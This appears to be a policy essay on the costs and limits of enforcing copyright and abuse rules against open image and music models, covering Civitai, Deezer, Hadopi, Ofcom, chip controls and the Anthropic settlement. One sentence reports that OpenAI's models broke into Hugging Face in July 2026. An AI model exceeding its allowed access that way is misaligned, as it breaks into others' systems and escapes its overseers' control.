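What a cloud firm can see depends on what it sells. If it rents out a bare machine, it knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, but the customer controls the software. If it runs the model for the customer, the prompts arrive on its own computers.

Civitai's image generator worked in the second way. The company OctoML received users' prompts and generated the pictures on Amazon's servers. 404 Media, a technology news site, found that OctoML executives had said that some of these pictures "could be categorized as child pornography". Civitai and OctoML introduced new measures against abuse after the investigation. If the same users had run the model at home, no hosting company would have been able to notice the pictures.

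Many people still generate pictures through services that run models for customers. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the restricted models on two such services, nearly all of them on Runware. These services could check a model before offering it and refuse individual prompts, but customers could then move to a less strict provider abroad.

Cloud rules would work best for the largest open models and do little about SDXL and its adapters, which people can run at home.

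Apple and Google can refuse to list an app that advertises fake nude pictures. But if an app runs its model on the phone, they don't see what users type. They also have difficulty judging a general image app that opens any model file the user supplies. App stores have no control over people who use a website or install a program on a desktop computer.

### How payment companies changed Civitai

Payment companies can threaten a site's income, though they can't see prompts or model files. Civitai had about 3 million registered users in November 2024. It sold them an on-site currency called Buzz, which they could spend on generating images or offer as a reward for fulfilling a request. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 4,847 of these paid requests and found that 323 were for depictions of real people, including some sexually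 explicit ones, which the site's rules prohibited.

Civitai (2025) says payment processors told the site in January 2025 to remove all sexual content or lose the ability to take payments. The site partly complied in April by banning depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It also stopped people from earning money from depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find.

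Copies of Civitai's models quickly appeared elsewhere. Wang and colleagues date the new rules to 23 April. In their data, 62% of the restricted models dating from April were on CivArchive, and 79% of those arrived there on 24 April. New uploads of such models to Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

The concession did not satisfy the payment companies, and card payments stopped on 23 May. The day before, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image of a real person, including fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Civitai said specialist payment companies required the change before they would continue talks. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law against publishing intimate images without consent.

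Users had already begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, whose rules prohibit depicting people without their consent. Other users moved their models to a rival host, Tensor.Art. In July, Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

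The 5,000 models on Hugging Face equal about 15% of the "Celebrity" models that the Oxford researchers counted on Civitai five months before the ban. More may have survived on other sites or private computers. But someone who wanted a model of a particular person could no longer just search the largest site for one. Wang and colleagues searched eight hosts in 2026 and found only 935 models advertised as imitating real people. They used a short list of keywords, though, so we can't tell from the two studies how much the supply fell.

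Civitai continued to allow pornography. To take payments, it sold gift cards and experimented with cryptocurrency, but the number of people buying Buzz fell from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. In October it turned Civitai Green, a version without sexual content, into a separate site that accepted cards through the payment company Stripe. The main site kept its sexual content. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a competitor's marketing page, says that in April 2026 Civitai moved its full catalogue to another address that takes only cryptocurrency.

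Payment companies therefore achieved in a few months what Civitai's own rules had not, but they could not make the site give up its most popular material. They have even less influence over people who give models away. They also decide what to block without a court finding it unlawful, and their choices can look arbitrary. A critic quoted by 404 Media objected that Stripe banned sex workers while profiting from AI platforms that exploited their images.

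Creators can't count on the same pressure to get them paid, because the payment companies were worried about sexual content, not copyright. A law could require payment companies to cut off sellers who refused to pay a levy on commercial supply, but this wouldn't affect models given away for free.

### Controlling what people publish

A platform can apply its rules to a song or picture without knowing whether the model that made it was open or proprietary. The French streaming service Deezer has done this for AI-generated music since January 2025. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that the service received about 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

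Deezer labels AI-generated tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. They account for 1–3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. A typical fraudster uploads songs and uses automated accounts to play them, hoping to collect royalties that would otherwise go to musicians. Deezer pays nothing for the fraudulent streams it detects. In July 2026 it said it would also delete AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had streamed for six months.

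The detector looks for faint traces that generators leave in the sound. Deezer says the detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At those rates, if 90,000 tracks of each kind arrived in a day, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than 9 human ones.

Simple changes to a track can make AI-generated music much harder to detect. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from Deezer's research team, reports that existing detectors are nearly perfect on unaltered tracks but become far less accurate when someone changes the speed or pitch. *MUSEBENCH* (2026) tested a detector labelled "Deezer", apparently a research model and not the company's live tool. The detector mistook 93.6% of AI tracks for human ones after their pitch or timing was changed.

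Dugelay and colleagues designed a detector to resist this trick. Speeding up a recording by a factor *k* changes every frequency *f* to *kf*. On a logarithmic scale:

log(*kf*) = log *k* + log *f*

The whole pattern therefore shifts by log *k* and keeps its shape. The new detector slides a template along the scale until it finds the pattern, and the size of the shift shows how much someone changed the speed. Uploaders can still try other changes, so platforms will have to keep updating their detectors.

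A detector may also fail to recognise music from a generator it has never encountered, as *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025) warns. Deezer says it has made progress on this and can add detection for almost any generator if it has examples of that generator's music. Examples are easier to get from open models, because Deezer can download a model and produce as many as it needs.

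Deezer's policy protects musicians' share of streaming royalties, but it doesn't pay them for the use of their songs in training. The detector can often identify which generator made a track, which could support a claim against the generator's developer, but it can't identify whose songs the generator was trained on. Deezer also has no influence over a café that generates its own background music and stops paying for human recordings.

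### Companies abroad with no local assets

Many of these measures assume that a company will obey an order or pay a fine. The dispute between the British online safety regulator, Ofcom, and the American message board 4chan shows what can happen when a company refuses. 4chan has more than 20 million monthly visitors, about 1.4 million of them in the United Kingdom, according to the law firm Katten.

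The daily penalty that Ofcom first imposed on 4chan reached its maximum of £6,000 after 60 days. On 19 March 2026 Ofcom added a fine of about £500,000. RPC's *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* attributes £450,000 of this to the site's failure to check users' ages before showing them pornography. 4chan's lawyer replied with jokes about a hamster. City AM's *'Here's a picture of a hamster'* reports that Ofcom had by then issued nearly £3 million in fines to technology companies, and that much of it was unpaid. 4chan and another American site have also sued Ofcom in Washington.

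Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) explains how the regulator tries to collect. If a company has assets in the United Kingdom, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs to seize them. Otherwise it has to find the company's owners and assets abroad, then hope that a foreign court will recognise the British judgment. Some companies deliberately register in places that require little information about who owns them.

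Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site that continues to break the law, but it can't do so merely because the site hasn't paid a fine. It has no power to shut down a site worldwide. Other options, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, are removing a site from search results and restricting its payments. Both depend on search and payment companies, which have more to lose in Britain than 4chan does.

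A small foreign host of AI models could ignore a copyright order in the same way. Hugging Face has more reason to comply because it has staff and customers in Europe. A regulator would hesitate to block all of Hugging Face over a few thousand files, because researchers and businesses rely on the rest. Blocking a smaller site such as CivArchive would disrupt less legitimate use, though people could get around the block with a virtual private network.

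An anonymous developer is harder to reach than 4chan, which has a company and a lawyer. The authorities can only ask hosts to remove the model file, and hosts in a country that rejects the foreign law may refuse.

### What controls built into chips could verify

Almost every model needs processors from a small number of manufacturers. Governments already restrict exports of the most powerful chips. Chips could also help enforce rules after they are sold, because they might be able to provide proof of their location, the software they are running or how much computing they have done.

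To check a chip's location, a trusted server could send it a random number. The chip would sign the number with a secret key and send it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away but not nearer. A smuggler could still cheat by extracting the key and answering from another device.

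Some data-centre processors can already sign a record of the software they start. A similar check could confirm that a cloud firm was running an approved version of a model. It would not reveal whether the developer had licensed the training pictures, or whether a picture of Tintin was an unlawful copy or a parody, because the chip performs the same kind of arithmetic in each case.

Limits on computing could help reveal when someone is training a large new model, which uses thousands of chips for weeks. They would not work against adapters that one graphics card can train in 15 minutes, because any limit low enough to catch that training would also interrupt video games and film editing. Computers that people already own would not have these limits.

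Nvidia has tried to restrict what people do with its gaming cards before. In 2021 it halved the speed at which some of them could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. It then accidentally published software that removed the limit from one model, and in 2022 the mining company NiceHash released a program that bypassed it on most of the others. Designing a chip to distinguish unlicensed pictures from licensed ones would be harder than designing one to detect mining, a repetitive calculation that is fairly easy to recognise.

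## What would enforcement cost, and who would bear it?

Rules on chips, hosts and users all cost money to enforce, and the regulator pays only part of the bill. There are four kinds of cost:

| Cost | Example | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Running the scheme | Staffing a regulator, or sending out levy payments | Taxpayers, or creators through deductions |
| Detecting and proving breaches | Tracing a user, or testing a model for a court case | Regulators, rightholders and internet providers |
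| Complying | Checking training data and keeping records | Developers, hosts and users |
| Losing lawful activity | A student drops a legal project, or a host removes a parody | The public |

### When a fine deters people

Economists often assume that people break a rule when they gain more from it than they expect to lose. On this view, a fine deters people if:

*p* × *F* > *g*

Here *p* is the chance that the authorities catch and fine an offender, *F* is the fine, and *g* is what the offender gains.

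Suppose a country charges people €60 a year to run image models at home. If the fine for not paying is €1,500, the chance of being fined in a given year has to be above 4% for paying to be cheaper than refusing. But people can delete files or encrypt their disks, so suppose only one investigation in four leads to a fine. The authorities would then have to investigate about 16% of users every year.

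The same country also has a rule for twenty hosts and providers, each of which would gain €1 million by ignoring it. All the figures in this table are assumptions:

| | Local users | Hosts and providers |
|---|---|---|
| Number covered | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Gain from a breach | €60 | €1 million |
| Fine | €1,500 | €15 million |
| Chance of a fine needed to deter | Above 4% | Above 6.7% |
| Investigations per year | 160,000 | 20 |
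| Cost per investigation | €500 | €200,000 |
| Annual budget | €80 million | €4 million |

Investigating a company costs 400 times as much as investigating a user, but the budget for companies is one-twentieth of the budget for users. Doubling the number of users would add €80 million to the authorities' costs, compared with €4 million for doubling the number of companies.

A higher fine would reduce the number of investigations needed. With a €15,000 fine, the authorities could deter users with 16,000 investigations costing €8 million. But that is a harsh penalty for avoiding a €60 charge, and many people couldn't pay it. The cheaper rule for companies also achieves less, because it doesn't affect people who already have a model.

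### France's warnings to file-sharers

France has tried to enforce copyright against individual users on a large scale. In 2010 a new government agency, Hadopi, began sending warnings to people suspected of sharing copyrighted files. Rightholders collected the internet addresses of people using file-sharing networks such as BitTorrent, and Hadopi asked internet providers to identify the subscribers. After two warnings, it could refer a persistent offender to a prosecutor, and the offender could be fined €1,500.

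The law originally also let courts suspend an offender's internet connection. According to a critic's account, Techdirt's *France’s Terrible Copyright Law, Hadopi, Is Not Quite Dead* (2026), a court ordered this only once, in 2013. The order was unenforceable because it covered only web access, and the provider had to keep the subscriber's email, telephone and television working.

Few people reached the final stage. TorrentFreak's *Seven Years of Hadopi* (2017) counts 583 court decisions, including 189 criminal convictions, from about nine million warnings. That is roughly one decision per 15,000 warnings. If each decision had brought a €1,500 fine, the expected penalty would have been about 10 cents per warning.

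France's anti-piracy agency, Hadopi, cost taxpayers €82 million in its first ten years and led to €87,000 in fines, according to a calculation by the French magazine Next INpact reported in TorrentFreak's *French Anti-Piracy Agency Generated €87,000 in Fines From €82m in Public Funding* (2020). By then it had sent 12.7 million warnings, at about €6.50 each. Internet providers also had costs. Bouygues Telecom put its bill for more than 2.4 million identification requests at €1.2 million, or about 50 cents each. Hadopi refused to pay, but France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ordered the state to compensate the company, according to IRIS Merlin.

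Fines are a poor measure of Hadopi's success, since its main aim was to persuade people to stop pirating. Hadopi credits its own methods with helping to reverse the growth of piracy. In 2019 it sent about 620,000 first warnings and 208,000 second ones, and took this as a sign that only a third of first-time offenders continued. But some people may have switched to methods that were harder to detect. TorrentFreak points out that Hadopi could not send warnings to people who used streaming sites, and that virtual private networks made many of the remaining file-sharers harder to trace.

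### The cost of searching private computers

Privacy law also limited the French scheme. On 30 April 2026, the Conseil d'État ruled that the scheme did not comply with European law. According to the court's summary, *Protecting copyright from piracy*, internet providers must store the data used to identify people who commit minor offences separately from other data. The agency that took over Hadopi's work must also get approval from a court or independent authority before it links a subscriber to pirated works for a third time. It can still send the first two warnings.

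Finding people who run AI models at home would be more intrusive than finding people who share films online. Someone who shares a film over BitTorrent reveals an internet address to everyone else sharing it, but a picture can be generated on a laptop without contacting anyone. An investigator would have to examine the laptop, which may also contain family photographs, medical letters and private messages. If a French authority needs independent approval to learn the title of the third film a person has pirated, it would probably need at least that to search the person's computer.

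In the illustration, the authorities find nothing they can punish in three-quarters of the 160,000 investigations. Officials would look through the files of these 120,000 people each year, many of whom would have paid the €60.

Such searches could also discourage lawful speech, a harm that would not appear in any agency's accounts. A cartoonist satirizing a minister, for example, might avoid using a local model if officials could inspect the drafts.

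### What it took to pay authors

Payment is easier to organise when a wealthy company used works with good ownership records. In July 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, whose books the company had downloaded from two pirate libraries. The court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works, at about $3,000 per work before costs.

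To qualify, a book needed a standard identification number and had to be registered on time with the US Copyright Office. The court overruled objections from authors who had not registered their books, because the settlement did not cover them. Finding the owners still took considerable work. The administrator gathered contact details from writers' organisations, more than 170 publishers, the Copyright Office and commercial sources such as Amazon. It sent notices to nearly 595,000 potential claimants.

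By mid-April 2026, people had claimed 91.3% of the works covered by the Anthropic settlement. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) compares this with class actions generally, where some estimates put the average claim rate below 10%. A $3,000 payment is worth the effort of filing a claim, and the administrator had searched hard for the owners. A fund that paid less and searched less thoroughly might attract far fewer claims.

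The lawyers first asked for $300 million, then reduced their request to $187.5 million. The judge awarded them $101.6 million, about 6.8% of the fund. Other legal expenses, $18.2 million reserved for future costs and $15,000 for each of three lead plaintiffs bring the deductions to about $122 million, or $254 per eligible work. If claimants for 440,490 works shared the rest, each work would receive about $3,130, not counting interest. Authors and publishers often have to split that sum.

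The administrator's estimated costs alone were about $15 million, or $31 per work. That is about 1% of a $3,000 payment, but it would be more than 40% of the €60 payment in the earlier levy example. A permanent levy could reduce the cost by registering creators once and paying them every year.

The settlement also depended on Anthropic having $1.5 billion to pay. If a court found that a volunteer had infringed copyright with a model like TintinIA, the rightholder might not even recover its legal costs.

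### Deductions and unclaimed money

A levy fund has to collect money, verify creators' identities, settle disputes and send payments. Private copying levies and collecting societies face the same tasks, and they usually deduct the cost before they pay anyone. Consider a €300 million fund that deducts 10% for administration and owes equal shares to five million creators. If a fifth of them never claim, the money divides as follows:

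| Use of the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Administration | €30 million |
| Unclaimed | €54 million |
| Paid to four million creators, at €54 each | €216 million |

The deduction and the claim rate are assumptions. The fund could keep the unclaimed money for late claims, spend it on culture or share it among those who claimed. Sharing it would favour creators who were easy to find.

*Takshashila Policy Advisory*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, raises this problem with India's proposed royalty scheme. It says verifying the identities and bank details of everyone with a claim would be practically impossible. It cites the lawyer Rahul Matthan's warning that much of the revenue would end up in a "black box" from which most individual artists couldn't claim a share. It also points to a labour welfare fund with ₹5,200 crore (52 billion rupees) that officials had collected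 but not paid out.

The think tank would rather let companies train on publicly available works unless the owners opt out. CCIA, which represents technology companies, adds that central licensing gives collecting societies more power without necessarily revealing how they distribute the money. The fund could answer that objection by publishing its accounts, but it would still have to identify the claimants.

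### How large a regulator would have to be

Staffing at the EU's AI Office gives some idea of what it costs to supervise companies. In 2026, before it received its full enforcement powers, the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people.

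In July the Commission announced that 38 more people would join the office to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). Since 2 August the office has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order companies to reduce risks (Wilson Sonsini, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*).

The office may still be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that the office has had trouble hiring and has €46.5 million in funding, compared with the £100 million that the UK AI Security Institute received at the start.

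Even 160 people could supervise only a small part of the market. If they had to check the 2.1 million public models that Xu and colleagues catalogued on Hugging Face, each person would be responsible for more than 13,000. A regulator of this size has to concentrate on a few large companies.

The office also depends on others to report problems. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the European Parliament member Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). National authorities will have to enforce many of the AI Act's rules for companies that use AI. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission about their national contact points for the Act.

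### Who pays to comply

Large developers pay the most to comply, but compliance can take a larger share of a small organisation's revenue. If keeping the required records costs €100,000 a year, that is 0.001% of revenue for a company that earns €10 billion, but 20% for a start-up that earns €500,000.

The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an impact assessment, compares four policies: keeping current law, requiring licences for all training, allowing training without permission, and allowing it unless owners opt out. It does not estimate their total costs in pounds because the evidence is still too uncertain, but it does describe who would probably pay.

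Requiring licences for all training would cost developers the most, and could be too expensive for small companies. About 70% of the AI companies in a British study had fewer than ten employees. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model might have to pay more if the original developer passed on its licensing costs, or lose access if that developer left the British market. Listing every copyrighted work used in training may also not be feasible, according to the assessment.

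An opt-out system would put more of the burden on creators. A photographer would have to learn how it works, mark each picture or website, monitor whether companies obeyed and take action against those that didn't. Developers would have to check for new opt-outs before each training run. Large international companies already do similar work for the EU, so the British rules would add relatively little to their costs. Either policy might require the government to create a new regulator, and it is unclear from the assessment who would fund it.

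Poor records make compliance expensive even for developers who want to obey the law. In *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025) cite an audit that found missing, wrong or unclear licence information for about 65% of datasets. LAION-5B, which was used in part of SDXL's training, has licence information for fewer than one entry in 1,000. Checking five billion pictures at one minute each would take about 49,000 years of full-time work. The same economists argue that legal uncertainty favours companies with large legal teams.

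| Who | Main burden | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Licences, records, audits and lawyers | Pass the cost on to customers, or delay a release |
| Start-up | Similar paperwork with far fewer staff | Change its product or move abroad |
| University | Establishing whether research exceptions cover a public model | Publish the research without the weights |
| Volunteer who publishes a derivative model | Explaining licences and training data, including data they never saw | Stop publishing, or use a pseudonym |

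Exemptions can protect the smaller groups. The AI Act's threshold for people who modify models already exempts most volunteers, and Open Future's levy would not charge a university for publishing weights under an open-source licence. But if exemptions are too broad, a large company could qualify by releasing its model through a small affiliate.

### Estimates of what Europe would lose

The largest estimate of lost activity comes from *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta funded for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. Biga estimates that the EU's current opt-out system will produce €942 billion more in economic output by 2035 than a system requiring permission for every work. With no restrictions on training, the gain would be €1.2 trillion, so by this estimate the right to opt out costs Europe €258 billion.

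The estimate depends on how much requiring permission would slow AI development. Meta has a direct interest in the answer, because it trains models on large amounts of other people's work. The estimate may still be right, but the British government was unwilling to put a figure on a similar comparison. Its assessment notes that spending on training data was only about 1% of global AI investment in 2024, though the share would rise if developers had to license everything. It also cites two think tanks that disagree about how much a licensing requirement would slow the use of AI in Britain.

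Biga's figures are also a poor guide to what a levy would cost, because a levy lets developers use the works without negotiating, the main expense in the comparison. Biga does warn that compulsory fees could harm a young industry. That would be a bigger concern if the fees applied to start-ups before they had any revenue.

### The uneven record of the EU Copyright Directive

The 2019 copyright directive shows how a law can impose costs on people it was meant to protect. EU countries had until 2021 to write it into national law, and many missed the deadline by more than a year. Techdirt's *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* (2026) quotes a May 2026 report by Communia, an association that campaigns for the public domain. Both Techdirt and Communia criticize strict copyright rules, but Communia's findings are about what the national laws contain, which anyone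 can check.

Article 15 of the directive gives press publishers a right to control some online uses of their articles, with limits to protect the public. Communia found that a significant number of countries had not fully implemented those limits. Some also refused to apply existing copyright exceptions to the new right, which gave publishers there broader protection than other rightholders.

Article 17 makes large platforms responsible for works that their users upload, so platforms often filter uploads. It also forbids them from blocking lawful uploads. Most countries repeated that rule in their own laws and left platforms and courts to work out how to follow it. A few added stronger safeguards, such as measures to prevent excessive blocking or deal with abusive claims.

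As a result, a person's chance of keeping a lawful parody online varies from country to country. A platform has a strong reason to block doubtful uploads, since leaving an infringing one online may cost it money, while blocking a parody usually harms only the person who made it. Similar rules for sites like Hugging Face could encourage them to remove lawful adapters too.

### What it costs to do nothing

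Governments would still face some of these costs if they left open models alone. Hadopi estimated that nearly 12 million people in France used pirated material in 2019 and that rightholders lost €1.03 billion as a result (Digital TV Europe's *France’s Hadopi counts cost of piracy* (2020)). It estimated that the state lost a further €332 million in taxes and other charges.

Hadopi's budget averaged about €8.2 million a year. If the estimate of rightholders' losses is right, preventing 0.8% of those losses would have saved rightholders as much as Hadopi cost taxpayers. Comparing the budget with prevented losses is fairer than comparing it with the fines, but the estimate may be too high, because Hadopi had an interest in a high figure and some people who watched a pirated film would never have paid for it.

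The British assessment does not estimate how much creators will lose to AI, but it puts the economic value produced by the UK's creative industries in 2024 at £146 billion, of which £62 billion came from software and computer services. If AI reduced the value of the rest by 1%, the loss would be £840 million a year. AI could also make some creative businesses more productive, so the sector might grow even while freelance illustrators lost work.

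Without a payment scheme, creators also have to enforce their own rights. At $3,000 per work, an author would need to win payment for 93 books to cover the $278,000 cost of an average American copyright suit. The Anthropic settlement made sense for authors because the legal costs were spread across hundreds of thousands of claims. According to the British assessment, many small rightholders can't afford to sue.

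Victims of misuse bear a different kind of burden. The 14.9 million downloads of Civitai's "Celebrity" models suggest the scale of the problem but don't measure the harm to each victim. A woman who discovers a fake nude picture of herself may have to search for copies, contact each website and explain the picture to an employer. Most of this burden never appears in a public budget, so a government that counts only its own spending will underestimate the harm of inaction.

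These losses are a reason to act, but they don't justify every method of enforcement. In the illustration, the rule for twenty companies would be worthwhile if it prevented more harm than the total of its €4 million budget and its costs to companies and lawful users. The rule for local users would have to prevent at least €80 million of harm, plus enough to justify searching the computers of 120,000 people who received no fine.
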